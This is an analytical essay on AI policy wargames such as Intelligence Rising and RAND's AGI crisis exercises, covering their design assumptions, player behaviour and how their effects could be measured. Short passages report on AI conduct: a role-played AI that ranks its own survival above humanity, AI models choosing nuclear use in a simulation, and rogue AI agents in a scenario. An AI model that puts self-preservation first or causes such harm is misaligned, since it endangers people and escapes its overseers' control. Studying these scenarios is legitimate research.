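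Before reporting that someone chose an outcome, the organisers of these games should show that a different outcome was possible. *Thumb on the scale* proposes this safeguard for AI evaluations, and it works equally well for games.

| Observation | What the design contributes | What players could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | Companies race ahead by default | Used their early actions to regulate the pace |
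| Teams deceive one another | Secret actions and rewards for getting ahead | Kept the agreements they had signed |
| China nationalises companies more often | Extra checks for the American team | Left the Chinese company independent |
| American policy is unstable | Only the American team faces elections | Kept a previous president's promises |
| China takes safety seriously | Everyone loses if RTAI is unsafe | Left safety research to others |
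| No team delays RTAI for safety | Rewards for developing RTAI | Accepted the facilitator's offer to wait |

The last two observations could have surprised the designers. Players generally portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, though no rule made Chinese teams more careful. No team delayed deploying RTAI for safety's sake, even when the facilitator offered the chance. The victory conditions encouraged this but didn't make it inevitable, since an unsafe system would have lost the game for everyone. The refusal to wait is more striking because many of these players were already worried about AI safety before the game.

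The result about China needs more caution. Over the years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. This shows that the game could change its designers' minds. Their new view may be correct, but it rests partly on watching Europeans and Americans, many from circles that care about AI risk, imagine a responsible Chinese government. To find out whether the real government would be so careful, a facilitator has to look at what it does.

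### The reply that the game is for teaching

The designers' main reply is that Intelligence Rising exists to teach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that when they sped up AI progress, they did not intend to convince players that the timeline was accurate. Similarly, a teacher can use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs fixed in advance to show why cooperation fails, without anyone calling the lesson circular.

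This is a good reply for the lesson about the incentive to underinvest in safety, which has support outside the game from the formal models and, more weakly, from the experiment with paid participants. The designers also have outside evidence that governments respond slowly to technology, and a game can make such evidence vivid without adding to it. They point to cars, where it took roughly a century of regulation before death rates began to bottom out, and to social media, which went unregulated for more than a decade.

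The reply works less well when the designers draw policy advice from what they saw. Their paper recommends, for example, that the American government consider preparing a legal route to nationalising AI companies, and presents its conclusions as strategic insights from the games. Nationalisation may be a good idea, but how often it worked in the games can't justify it, because a facilitator decided whether it worked. Players are also unlikely to separate the lesson from the prediction. Someone who watches three governments in a row react too late will probably conclude that real ones do the same, whatever the game's purpose.

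### Making the designers' influence visible

The easiest remedy is to disclose the assumptions in the debrief, as Avin and colleagues did with the game's sped-up AI progress. Facilitators could do the same for the zero-sum victory conditions, the extra checks on American nationalisation and the assumption that companies move faster than governments. They could also name one or two rulings that changed the course of the game and ask how it might have gone had they ruled differently. Players can then discount what they have seen, though they won't know by how much.

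Facilitators can also record the reason for each important ruling. *Thumb on the scale* cites a warning from earlier work on wargame failures about the "hand wave", an event that breaks the game's own rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. Writing down the main assumption behind each ruling makes these events easier to catch. For example, players can use the debrief to dispute a ruling that "the blockade failed because the American fleet was already nearby". Wargamers have a rule of thumb that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, although Epstein could not trace it to a published source and has not tested it.

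Rotating facilitators helps only if they have different views. Three people ran all 43 sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. All three had helped to create the game, were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and regularly exchanged lessons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the team has been adding facilitators since 2023. A former trade negotiator or a specialist on Chinese politics would be a better check on the facilitators' rulings than a fourth person from the same field. A panel of such people could rule on the few actions most likely to decide a game.

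The strongest remedy is for other groups to build games on different assumptions, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for. For instance, a group could run the same race under two sets of victory conditions. In one, a team would win only by building safe RTAI itself. In the other, every team would win if anyone built it safely. If players still cut corners under shared victory, the original game's scoring would not fully explain why they race. If they slowed down, players of the original game would have learned more about its scoring than about AI.

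## What players did in 43 games

Most of what is known about how people behave in Intelligence Rising comes from its three senior facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. They excluded more than 30 earlier events at which Avin and colleagues tested the game.

### How the facilitators gathered their findings

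The study relies largely on memory. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the game in four stages and ranking the prominence of eleven themes, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client.

Alexander Saeri, the paper's fourth author, who had not facilitated the games, led the exercise that turned the facilitators' memories into findings. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Working alone, each facilitator listed the insights that decision-makers need to hear, the behaviour that recurred, and how running the games had changed their own views. They then put their answers on a shared online whiteboard, grouped them and discussed the groups. They identified 25 trends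 in the recurring behaviour, grouped into 12 clusters.

The facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, which kept one confident facilitator from steering the others at the start. But the three lists are not independent observations of the same games. The paper's appendix names a single facilitator for 33 of the 43 games, so most games were seen by only one of the three, who was also busy running the session. Some games had been played almost four years before the study ended.

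Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report the rankings of the eleven themes. The paper could have used them to give numbers in some places where it says "often" or "common," even though there were forms for only 17 games.

### Who played

| Group | Games | Paid games |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 |
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
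| Conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

The paper divides the 38 games outside conferences into 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. This is probably because one of the 22 paid games, according to the appendix, took place at an American conference in March 2023, although the main text describes all the conference games as unpaid. The correct split is therefore 21 paid and 17 unpaid. The error doesn't affect any of the findings.

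Nineteen of the games were for students or trainees. The five conference games had 20 to 60 players each and all took place at events of the effective altruism community, where many people worry about AI risk or work on it. The other 38 games had between 4 and 20 players, usually 8 to 12. If each of those 38 had 8 to 12 players, all 43 games together would have had about 400 to 750.

In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, most were training to do so, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players worked in these fields or were training to.

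Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report players' ranks, so we don't know how many of the 43 games included serving officials or senior executives, or whether any did. None of the games had a government body as its client, though officials may have come to a think tank's session or a conference. Executives may have joined the six games for AI and insurance companies.

Officials have been among the game's wider audience. According to Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), the charity's clients have included government teams working on AI policy and technology foresight. By April 2024 it had also run two "high-stakes" games with an AI consultancy that wanted to bring together industry, government and civil society. The charity doesn't give the number or seniority of the officials who played. It estimated that about 150 people had participated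 since November 2022 by multiplying 19 recorded games by an assumed average of eight players. CSER mentions users at leading AI laboratories but doesn't identify them.

The 43 games mainly show how young, well-educated Europeans and Americans with an interest in AI imagine leaders would behave. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth and asked to play it, so probably few players found the subject far-fetched.

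Twenty-seven of the 43 games took place before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The facilitators noticed that later players knew more about AI risk, played their roles more confidently and focused more on the difficult parts of the race. The paper rarely separates the two periods, so a statement about "most games" covers both.

### How the race usually went

| What players did | How often, in the paper's words |
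|---|---|
| Stole AI models or research secrets | "one of the most common things seen in all games" |
| Acted deceptively in private | "in most games" |
| Developed AI faster than governments could respond | "in most games" |
| Lost global stability because policy was slow | "nearly always" |
| Attacked the leader when in second place | "in quite a few games" |
| Broke an agreement to slow down or to build RTAI jointly | "usually", in the few games that had one |
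| Cut corners on safety near the end, as a company | "frequently" |
| Delayed deploying RTAI over an imminent safety concern | never |

Company players often lobbied both their own government and the rival country's about the dangers of AI. Some supported this with their own safety research or set up a joint safety organisation with a government. As RTAI came within reach, they moved most of their researchers to advancing AI, then hurried to develop the missing safety technologies and urged other teams to help.

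Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical, but the lobbying may have been sincere. A company that would lose the race by slowing down alone has good reason to want governments to pay for safety or require it of everyone. The study doesn't report what players were thinking when they cut corners, so we can't tell whether they were being cynical or believed they would lose if they slowed down alone.

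Only the last row of the table has an exact figure. Suppose a team could have waited in 40 of the games but never did. That record would be unlikely if similar teams in similar games waited more than about 7% of the time. It would be strong evidence about this game's players, but it would be evidence about real companies only if they faced the same rewards and reasoned the same way.

#### Theft and attack

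Early in a game, teams mainly used their cyber power to spy on rivals or sabotage their research. Later, cyber power often decided the outcome. In a situation that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as surprisingly common, one country and its company led in AI research while the other pair led in hacking. If the hackers stole the research in the final turn, both sides could suddenly deploy RTAI. If the leading side had neglected safety to get ahead, it lost its lead and both sides had unsafe systems.

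Few teams made it a priority to audit laboratories that were close to RTAI, although secret research was so common.

The runner-up often had a reason to attack even when the leader was being careful. RTAI may give its owner a decisive advantage, so a state that is behind may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety work wasted because such a state started a conflict to keep its adversary's values from dominating the world, rather than out of fear of an accident. To avoid an attack, a country must therefore build its AI safely and also convince its rivals that they will survive its success.

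Fighting never improved the final turns. It destroyed data centres, made teams lose researchers and safety work, and gave them a reason to deploy whatever they had before it was too late. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip plants by force, mainly to gain computing power. Cutting off chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the other teams more hostile.

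The facilitators also found that building up armies was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because rivals can see an army grow, whereas a team can prepare a cyberattack in secret. Players also seemed to think hacking broke fewer norms than military force.

#### Governments in the race

The games produced three kinds of race. Companies raced each other when governments let them act freely. In most games, governments competed indirectly by funding their companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly. To do this, they often had to take control of a company first, because companies were better at research.

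American companies hid work from their own government much more often than Chinese companies did. They typically wanted something in return for cooperating, such as lighter regulation. Late in the game, some had as much money to spend on AI as the government, and more research capacity.

The paper's account of policy mostly describes governments acting too late, but players sometimes took strong action on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments could become complacent in the same way and regain interest only after a serious accident. In a few games, AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election, but only near the end of the game.

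### How one treaty broke down

A treaty collapsed within minutes in an online session that Gruetzemacher ran for people from AI Safety Camp, a training programme for AI safety research. The session appears to be one of the 43, since the appendix lists a remote game that he ran for a training course in February 2021. Two people played the US government, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. One of the US government players later said that the team that had pushed hardest for a treaty helped to break it.

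The Americans began by proposing that everyone publish their safety research. After six years of game time, the teams had signed the Singapore Agreement, named after the chat channel where they negotiated it. The United States promised to keep Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, and China promised to do the same with Tencent. The treaty had no arbiter and didn't bind companies outside the game, which carried on with their research.

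China had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. China's player had taken part in an earlier game, expected the other players to be kind people who wanted AI to be safe, and planned to outmanoeuvre them. An early draft of the treaty committed China to a ban on hacking. China's player left that line out of the revised draft, and the American player signed it in a hurry without noticing the omission.

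China then came close to winning the game through its lead in cyber power. To prevent this, the American player agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty by developing a cyber weapon. Alphabet's player instead researched human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI. The player reasoned that Alphabet had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, so if anyone was going to build such a system, it should be Alphabet. The player meant to do this secretly but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so everyone found out.

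The American team had already used both of its actions for the turn. The American player had about two minutes to think of a response but didn't find one. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The Americans tried to put their country under Chinese leadership, failed the roll, and then defended Alphabet while it tried to finish AGI with its one remaining die. That roll also failed. American nuclear strikes did not stop China from gaining a decisive advantage, and the game ended with a safe Chinese system and communist rule over the world.

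Afterwards, the American player was unnerved by how easily a slim chance of winning had outweighed the wish to cooperate. The player concluded that a Chinese victory would have been better than risking everyone's defeat, and that the penalty for breaking the treaty should have been much higher. A participant in a different, much larger game about AI, described by Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, similarly remarked that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals.

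The American player had not wanted a race. The treaty failed because one signatory feared losing to another in a field the treaty no longer covered, and tried to catch up by allowing research the treaty banned. A real agreement that limits AI research may therefore also need to limit anything else that could give one side a decisive lead.

Much of the story also depended on accidents and the rules. A lead of three points in cyber power wins the game, so the American player faced a deadline that no real government would. Alphabet revealed its breach because of a misunderstanding. Gruetzemacher thought this disclosure made the story less realistic, and that whether Alphabet could hide its work from Washington should have been decided by a die roll.

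The ending also seems to conflict with the study's firmest finding. After defeating its rivals, China chose to build Comprehensive AI Services and spent years checking their safety before fully deploying them. This looks like a team delaying RTAI for the sake of safety, unless the facilitators counted only teams that held back a finished system. The delay came when China had no rivals left to race, as the theory predicts. This suggests that players who rushed in other games were not simply indifferent to safety.

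### What went with better endings

Games ended best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Teams also did better when they paused AI development before anyone reached AGI or its equivalent, because this left time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators never saw a team hold back a finished system, but an earlier pause may be easier to agree on because no team is yet one roll away from victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that these cautious approaches may be less realistic than the rest of the play.

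They also came to regard a guarantee of autonomy as critical when only one RTAI system is likely to dominate. Whoever builds RTAI first promises to let other states, democratic or not, keep their own governments and values. This removes much of the runner-up's reason to attack. But a country with RTAI could break its promise, and nobody might be strong enough to object. To make the promise credible, rivals would have to agree on safeguards inside the AI itself and inspect each other's work to check for them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that states have never cooperated to this extent on such sensitive technology.

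In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety, sometimes only halfway through. The facilitators think these champions were often crucial in steering games towards safer deployment. But if games that ended in disaster nearly always had a champion too, having one can't explain much of the difference between good and bad endings. The ending may depend more on what the champion persuaded others to do.

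The facilitators no longer expect everyone to contribute equally to safety research. They think arrangements for sharing it are worthwhile even if some companies and states take advantage of others' work. Sharing also has to start well before the last turn.

Treaties and pauses may not have caused the better endings. Cooperative players are more likely to sign a treaty and less likely to attack anyone, so their character could explain both the treaty and the better ending. The facilitator may also give a careful group better odds on the final roll. Organisers could test whether treaties themselves help by randomly assigning half of their groups to start with a verified treaty in force, then comparing what players in each half do next.

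Such a comparison would also require knowing how many of the 43 games ended well, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say. They attribute some of their optimism to "a handful of games".

### How far to trust the patterns

"Quite a few" of 43 games could mean six or twenty, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the runner-up usually attacks, and researchers can't compare the results with those of another team's games. Facilitators with no form to consult may also overestimate how often games ended in war, because people remember dramatic events more easily than dull ones.

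The facilitators were also reporting on a game they had designed to warn people about AI, which they already believed was dangerous. That belief is more likely to be the main source of bias than money is, since they often worked without pay and Technology Strategy Roleplay earned only about £8,700 from its charitable activities in the 18 months to April 2024, compared with about £223,000 in donations. When a session goes wrong in the way they expected, they have little reason to ask whether another facilitator would have seen the same thing.

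RAND has since published insights from 26 games about losing control of AI, which it ran between June 2025 and February 2026, and it too drew on feedback from players. According to War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, because resources are limited.

The same article gives an example of how much a small change can matter. A team of wargamers had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received more nuclear weapons. When the team told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The team ran each version only a few times, and AI models may not behave as people do, but the result is a reason to suspect that Intelligence Rising's victory conditions explain some of the attacks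 by runners-up.

The patterns are still good teaching material because each suggests a question to ask about a real plan. Would a company's safety strategy still work if its most advanced model were stolen? What would the country in second place do if it learned its rival was about to deploy RTAI? If a signatory broke a treaty, who could respond within hours, and with what? An official can use these questions to find gaps in a policy without knowing how often each problem came up in the games. An instructor could also hand out the story of the Singapore Agreement and ask when the American team should have acted differently.

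There is very little support for using the patterns as forecasts. They don't show how likely it is that an AI race will end in war, that a treaty will fail or that China will take more care than the United States. Such forecasts would require evidence that students and AI specialists make the same choices in an afternoon as governments and companies do over years, and nobody has tested this for AI.

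Some parts of the pattern could be tested before anyone builds RTAI. The facilitators could list events that the games lead them to expect over the next two years, such as thefts of AI models, secret breaches of safety commitments or companies asking governments to pay for safety research. They could give each event a probability and ask forecasters who have never played to do the same. If the facilitators' forecasts proved more accurate, that would be the first good evidence that the games reveal something about the real race.

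## Exercises built on a fixed crisis, and the risk of teaching people to race

Players of Intelligence Rising cause their own crises over a simulated decade. In the main alternative, the designers write a crisis in advance, and participants have about two hours to advise a leader on how to respond. This format suits busy people, but it leaves out the years of choices that led to the crisis. The designers also decide what the rival country has done, which makes these games easier to criticize for teaching people to race.

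### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Rich Girven, who works on the programme, said RAND had run 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 places, or 13 to 14 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND chose this format. They expect the American government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to plan for everything in advance. RAND therefore uses the exercises to find out what officials would need to know in a crisis, and which capabilities and written plans they would wish they had. Participants need no preparation. Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future,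 in a world otherwise much like the present.

In Two Moonshots, the participants make up the National Security Council committee, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session goes as follows:

1. An expert briefs the committee on China's $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months.
2. Participants question the expert, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president.
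3. They learn of the American company's claim to have reached AGI and its request for support, and discuss what to recommend now.
4. The facilitator asks them to reassess their first response. In some of RAND's exercises, participants also work out what the government could have done before the crisis.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants in the six runs spent much of their time on what they didn't know. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company, which had a reason to exaggerate, had built AGI. They also debated what was holding American developers back. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a case for giving companies access to classified data.

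The most important disagreement was over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China.

The committee's first recommendation has no effect on the second turn. A committee that proposes talks with Beijing never finds out whether Beijing would have agreed, and one that proposes sabotage never faces retaliation.

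A fixed crisis can still show participants that they guessed wrong. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the committee doesn't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, it learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. Participants thought that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, but that stopping rogue AI agents would require rapid cooperation with China. A group that had prepared to confront China could therefore see the harm its guess might have done.

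### Who takes part

At the usual 10 to 16 people a session, the six runs of Two Moonshots would have involved between 60 and 96 participants. Smith and colleagues report that the Robot Insurgency runs had 50 participants. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held very senior posts, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One session consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, so a finding about "participants" may describe very different people from one session to the next.

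RAND has also run exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 serving senior officials playing cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer solve the problem.

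RAND ran 26 games about economic and social disruption between April 2025 and May 2026, and business leaders joined some of them. The players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also included former officials, civil society leaders and researchers.

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted a war game for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reports that the scenario began with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Suspected Chinese hackers then attacked American ports, railways and airports. The lawmakers had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. According to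 the House Committee on Homeland Security, the game used an AI agent trained on public information about both countries' cyber strategies to simulate the attacks.

That game was about using AI in a conflict, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that players had to weigh speed against safety when developing AI. So a game about AI and China can reach powerful people without teaching them why competitors underinvest in safety.

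### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its own forecast, in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027 by helping to build better AI. AI advances on the forecast's fixed timetable, but players decide how their characters respond. More than 200 people, including policymakers, have taken part, according to a profile by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals.

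In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. A dice roll at the start determined its values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Giving the AI its own player lets the others experience relying on a system that may be working against them.

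Adler points out that a person can't plan as well as a superintelligence, so the game may make a hostile AI too easy to beat. It may also make hostile AI seem too likely, because the organisers decide what the dice can produce and believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI behave as intended. As with the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, players can learn what might follow from a bad result, but not how likely that result is.

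### A decade of choices or one crisis

| | Intelligence Rising | Two Moonshots | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time simulated | 8 to 12 years | Two stages of one crisis | A few months per round |
| Who decides what China does | A team | The designers | A player |
| Do earlier choices change later events? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can players invest in safety? | Yes, every turn | They can only recommend it | Yes, if they run an AI company |
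| What players practise | Balancing speed against safety | Giving advice on doubtful information | Dealing with an AI that has its own aims |

Underinvestment in safety is hard to teach with a fixed crisis because it builds up over many decisions. A team in Intelligence Rising may put all its researchers on capabilities for three turns in a row, each time for a good reason, and then face poor odds on the final safety roll, which the players can trace to their own choices. In Two Moonshots, the American company has made all of these choices before the exercise starts. Participants can ask how safe its system is, but they won't feel the temptation to neglect safety that might have made it unsafe.

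A fixed crisis is better for teaching judgement under pressure. The two-year turns of Intelligence Rising are far too long for players to discover that no agency can check a company's claim to have built AGI. Participants in Two Moonshots ran into that problem immediately. The officials in Europe did too, because they had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. They also argued over whether they faced a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance.

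Even with a fixed crisis, comparisons between groups aren't perfect. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. The prepared options matter in any such exercise, because a committee with two hours will probably spend most of that time on them.

A fixed-crisis exercise is probably better for officials who will have to respond to an AI emergency. A longer game is better for people who write the rules companies compete under, because they need to understand how an emergency develops from decisions that seemed reasonable at the time.

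### How a game could encourage racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh make the argument behind the objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argue that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because such talk makes countries feel insecure and hinders dialogue, which can help start a real race. In a real race, developers have reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict rises. Winning is dangerous too, because it could concentrate power among those who control the technology. They recommend presenting AI as something countries can develop responsibly and for their common benefit.

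A game about an AI race repeats this description for hours to people who may later make policy. This could do the most harm where trust could have prevented a race. In the earlier two-country example where acceleration added a danger cost of 30, a country did better by holding back only if it was at least 53% sure that its rival would too. An official who was 60% sure before a game and 50% sure after it would switch from restraint to racing, although nothing about AI or China had changed. With a danger cost of 10, the example was a prisoner's dilemma, and the official would have favoured racing all along.

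Two Moonshots goes further than lowering trust by making China's decision to race part of the scenario. Participants can still propose an agreement, but their rival has already accelerated, which is the situation where the case for restraint is weakest in the two-country example. They also see only the American side, so they may never consider that Beijing might have launched its programme in response to American companies.

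China plays a similar role in several of RAND's other scenarios. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of another scenario, in which a new Chinese AI system rapidly closes the security gaps that American spies had been using. Many participants wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before they lost it, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. But the designers had told them their access was disappearing, so their urgency came partly from the scenario.

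It is hard to tell how much the congressional game influenced what players said later. At the session, Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the lawmakers' participation, told the other players that China was only three to five months behind, which he considered too close. Afterwards he called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race". This looks like the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, but his remark at the session suggests he may already have held that view. Lawmakers also hear about the race from the industry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before the game, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In the same month, Anthropic gave members of the Homeland Security committee a live demonstration of its Mythos model.

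The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion in which panellists who advise on AI policy agreed that American strategy has to take account of China, but warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

### One crisis, opposite recommendations

RAND found that the same crisis led people to recommend opposite policies. According to Predd and colleagues, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

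This counts against the strongest form of the objection, since a scenario that opened with a Chinese race to AGI did not lead everyone to recommend racing. But it also gives the objection some support, because if people's recommendations depend on which danger they have in mind, an exercise that keeps drawing attention to China could lead more of them to recommend racing. The finding doesn't show that this happened, since participants may have formed their views before the exercise.

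Groups given other scenarios had different discussions. The European officials, whose crisis did not involve a race with China, debated whether to share information about threats widely, even with potential adversaries. In the games about economic disruption, players saw that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could make unrest at home worse, while slowing down could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position. They found no easy answer. The groups also differed in nationality and background, so the scenarios may not explain why their discussions differed.

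### Letting players try restraint

Defenders of the games can reply that players see the downsides of racing, as the American player in the Singapore Agreement game did, and can try to reach agreements. A player who has watched a treaty fail in a game for lack of inspections may ask for inspections in a real one.

Two variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise show how much players can learn about agreements from a game. In one, the American government was very worried about AI and led an international effort to pause its development, and the humans won easily, according to a player who took part in both. In the other, China was the worried government but couldn't get support even from economic partners such as Brazil, and the AIs won easily.

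The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and would probably have won a race, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed a pause, it had little to offer an American government determined to continue. One session of each variant is very weak evidence about real diplomacy, and one of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. The sessions are still valuable for teaching, because an American player can learn from them that their own country may be the one best placed to stop the race.

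This reply is much weaker for Two Moonshots, because participants can recommend an understanding with China but nobody is there to accept the offer, reject it or cheat. RAND could fix this with little effort by having a specialist on China answer the committee's proposals between turns. It could also write a second version of the later turn, in which Beijing agrees to inspections. RAND has experience with other formats, including the game described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), which explores how AGI could change relations between states.

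Giving China a voice would also make the exercise more realistic. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. An official who has only practised responding to Chinese threats is poorly prepared for such talks.

### What evidence would decide the question

The best test would randomly assign similar people to three groups. The first would play Two Moonshots as RAND wrote it. The second would face the same crisis but could negotiate with people playing the Chinese side, and the third would read and discuss the same facts without playing. Before and after, everyone would estimate how likely Beijing was to keep to a verified limit on AI development and say whether the United States should speed up.

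If the objection is right, people who play the original version should move further towards racing than those who only read about it. If the defenders are right, players who can negotiate should become more willing to support a verified limit. Both could be right, in which case organisers should change how they run the games rather than abandon them.

Researchers would need to report results separately for people who initially worried mainly about China and those who worried mainly about safety. A game could push the two groups further apart, making agreement on policy harder, without changing the average view.

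RAND's programme is large enough for such a test. If 40% of one group and 60% of another ended up supporting a joint limit, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about eight sessions per group, or perhaps twice as many because people in the same session influence one another. The obstacle is that wargames rarely include adequate control runs, even when their organisers call them analytic, as War on the Rocks found.

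Even if a game clearly made players more distrustful of China, it may not have misled them, because Beijing might really break an agreement. To find out, researchers would have to compare the players' expectations with what China actually does, for instance in the new talks. They would also need to track what players do after the game, because an official who becomes more suspicious of China may demand better inspections instead of a faster race.

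## How the effects on participants are measured

Players can enjoy a workshop without learning anything from it, and what they do learn may never affect a decision. An organiser who wants to influence AI policy therefore has to measure players' satisfaction, learning, changes in attitude and later behaviour separately, along with any resulting changes in policy.

| Effect | What could detect it | What could go wrong |
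|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A rating form at the end of the session | People may enjoy a game that teaches them nothing |
| Learning | A test with right and wrong answers, in different versions before and after | With only one version, players may remember the questions |
| Changed attitudes | The same opinion questions before, just after and months later | Players may give the answers they think the organisers want |
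| Changed conduct | An unannounced decision task, or records of real decisions, months later | People who sign up may already act differently from those who don't |
| Changed policy | Drafts, minutes and interviews that trace a decision back to a participant | Many other influences act on the same decision |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. In the climate game ClimarisQ, the player runs public policy and tries to keep the environment, the budget and their own popularity from collapsing. Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026), who designed the game, surveyed 77 of its players in *ClimarisQ*. The players rated its scientific content 4.4 out of 5 on average. But many said they had learned no new facts, often because they already knew the science, and most said the game had not substantially changed their everyday lives. Several felt they better understood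 the trade-offs in climate policy, but the survey can't show whether they did, because it collected only their impressions, and only after they had played.

*Gamified Disaster Education* (Heidenreich, Kox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-perceived knowledge, which people report, from factual knowledge, which a test can measure. Asking players whether they now understand race dynamics measures how much they think they know. To test what they do know, an organiser could give them the payoffs for two countries and ask whether one would still gain by racing if it fully trusted the other.

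Most attitudes can't be marked in this way. If a player raises their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 40%, nobody knows whether they are now closer to the truth. Organisers who judged workshops by this number alone would give the highest score to the one that frightened people most.

### What is known about Intelligence Rising

After more than 30 early events, Avin and colleagues reported that satisfaction appeared high, though their paper gives no ratings. Most players were interested in playing again, and many wanted to read more about the organisations and strategies they had met in the game.

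The published evidence that these games change attitudes consists of facilitators' observations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", which was not obvious to them at the start. They think the game made it normal to discuss transformative AI in professional settings where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative. They also report that players who arrived with confident views about the future of AI came to appreciate how uncertain it is, and that players learned how much cybersecurity and computing power matter.

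One player whose views changed a lot would be enough to show that big changes are possible, so the statement can be true even if most players did not change their views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that the experience often conveys the scale and speed of change better than abstract discussion does, but they give no results for a group that only had the discussion. Facilitators are also badly placed to judge the effects, because they talk to players face to face just after an intense game. A player who found the game far-fetched may thank them and leave without saying so.

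Players often disputed that one company could become rich enough to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a realistic view of markets, but also suggest that players have trouble imagining extreme scenarios. An evaluator with no stake in the game might take the objection as a sign that part of the scenario is unconvincing.

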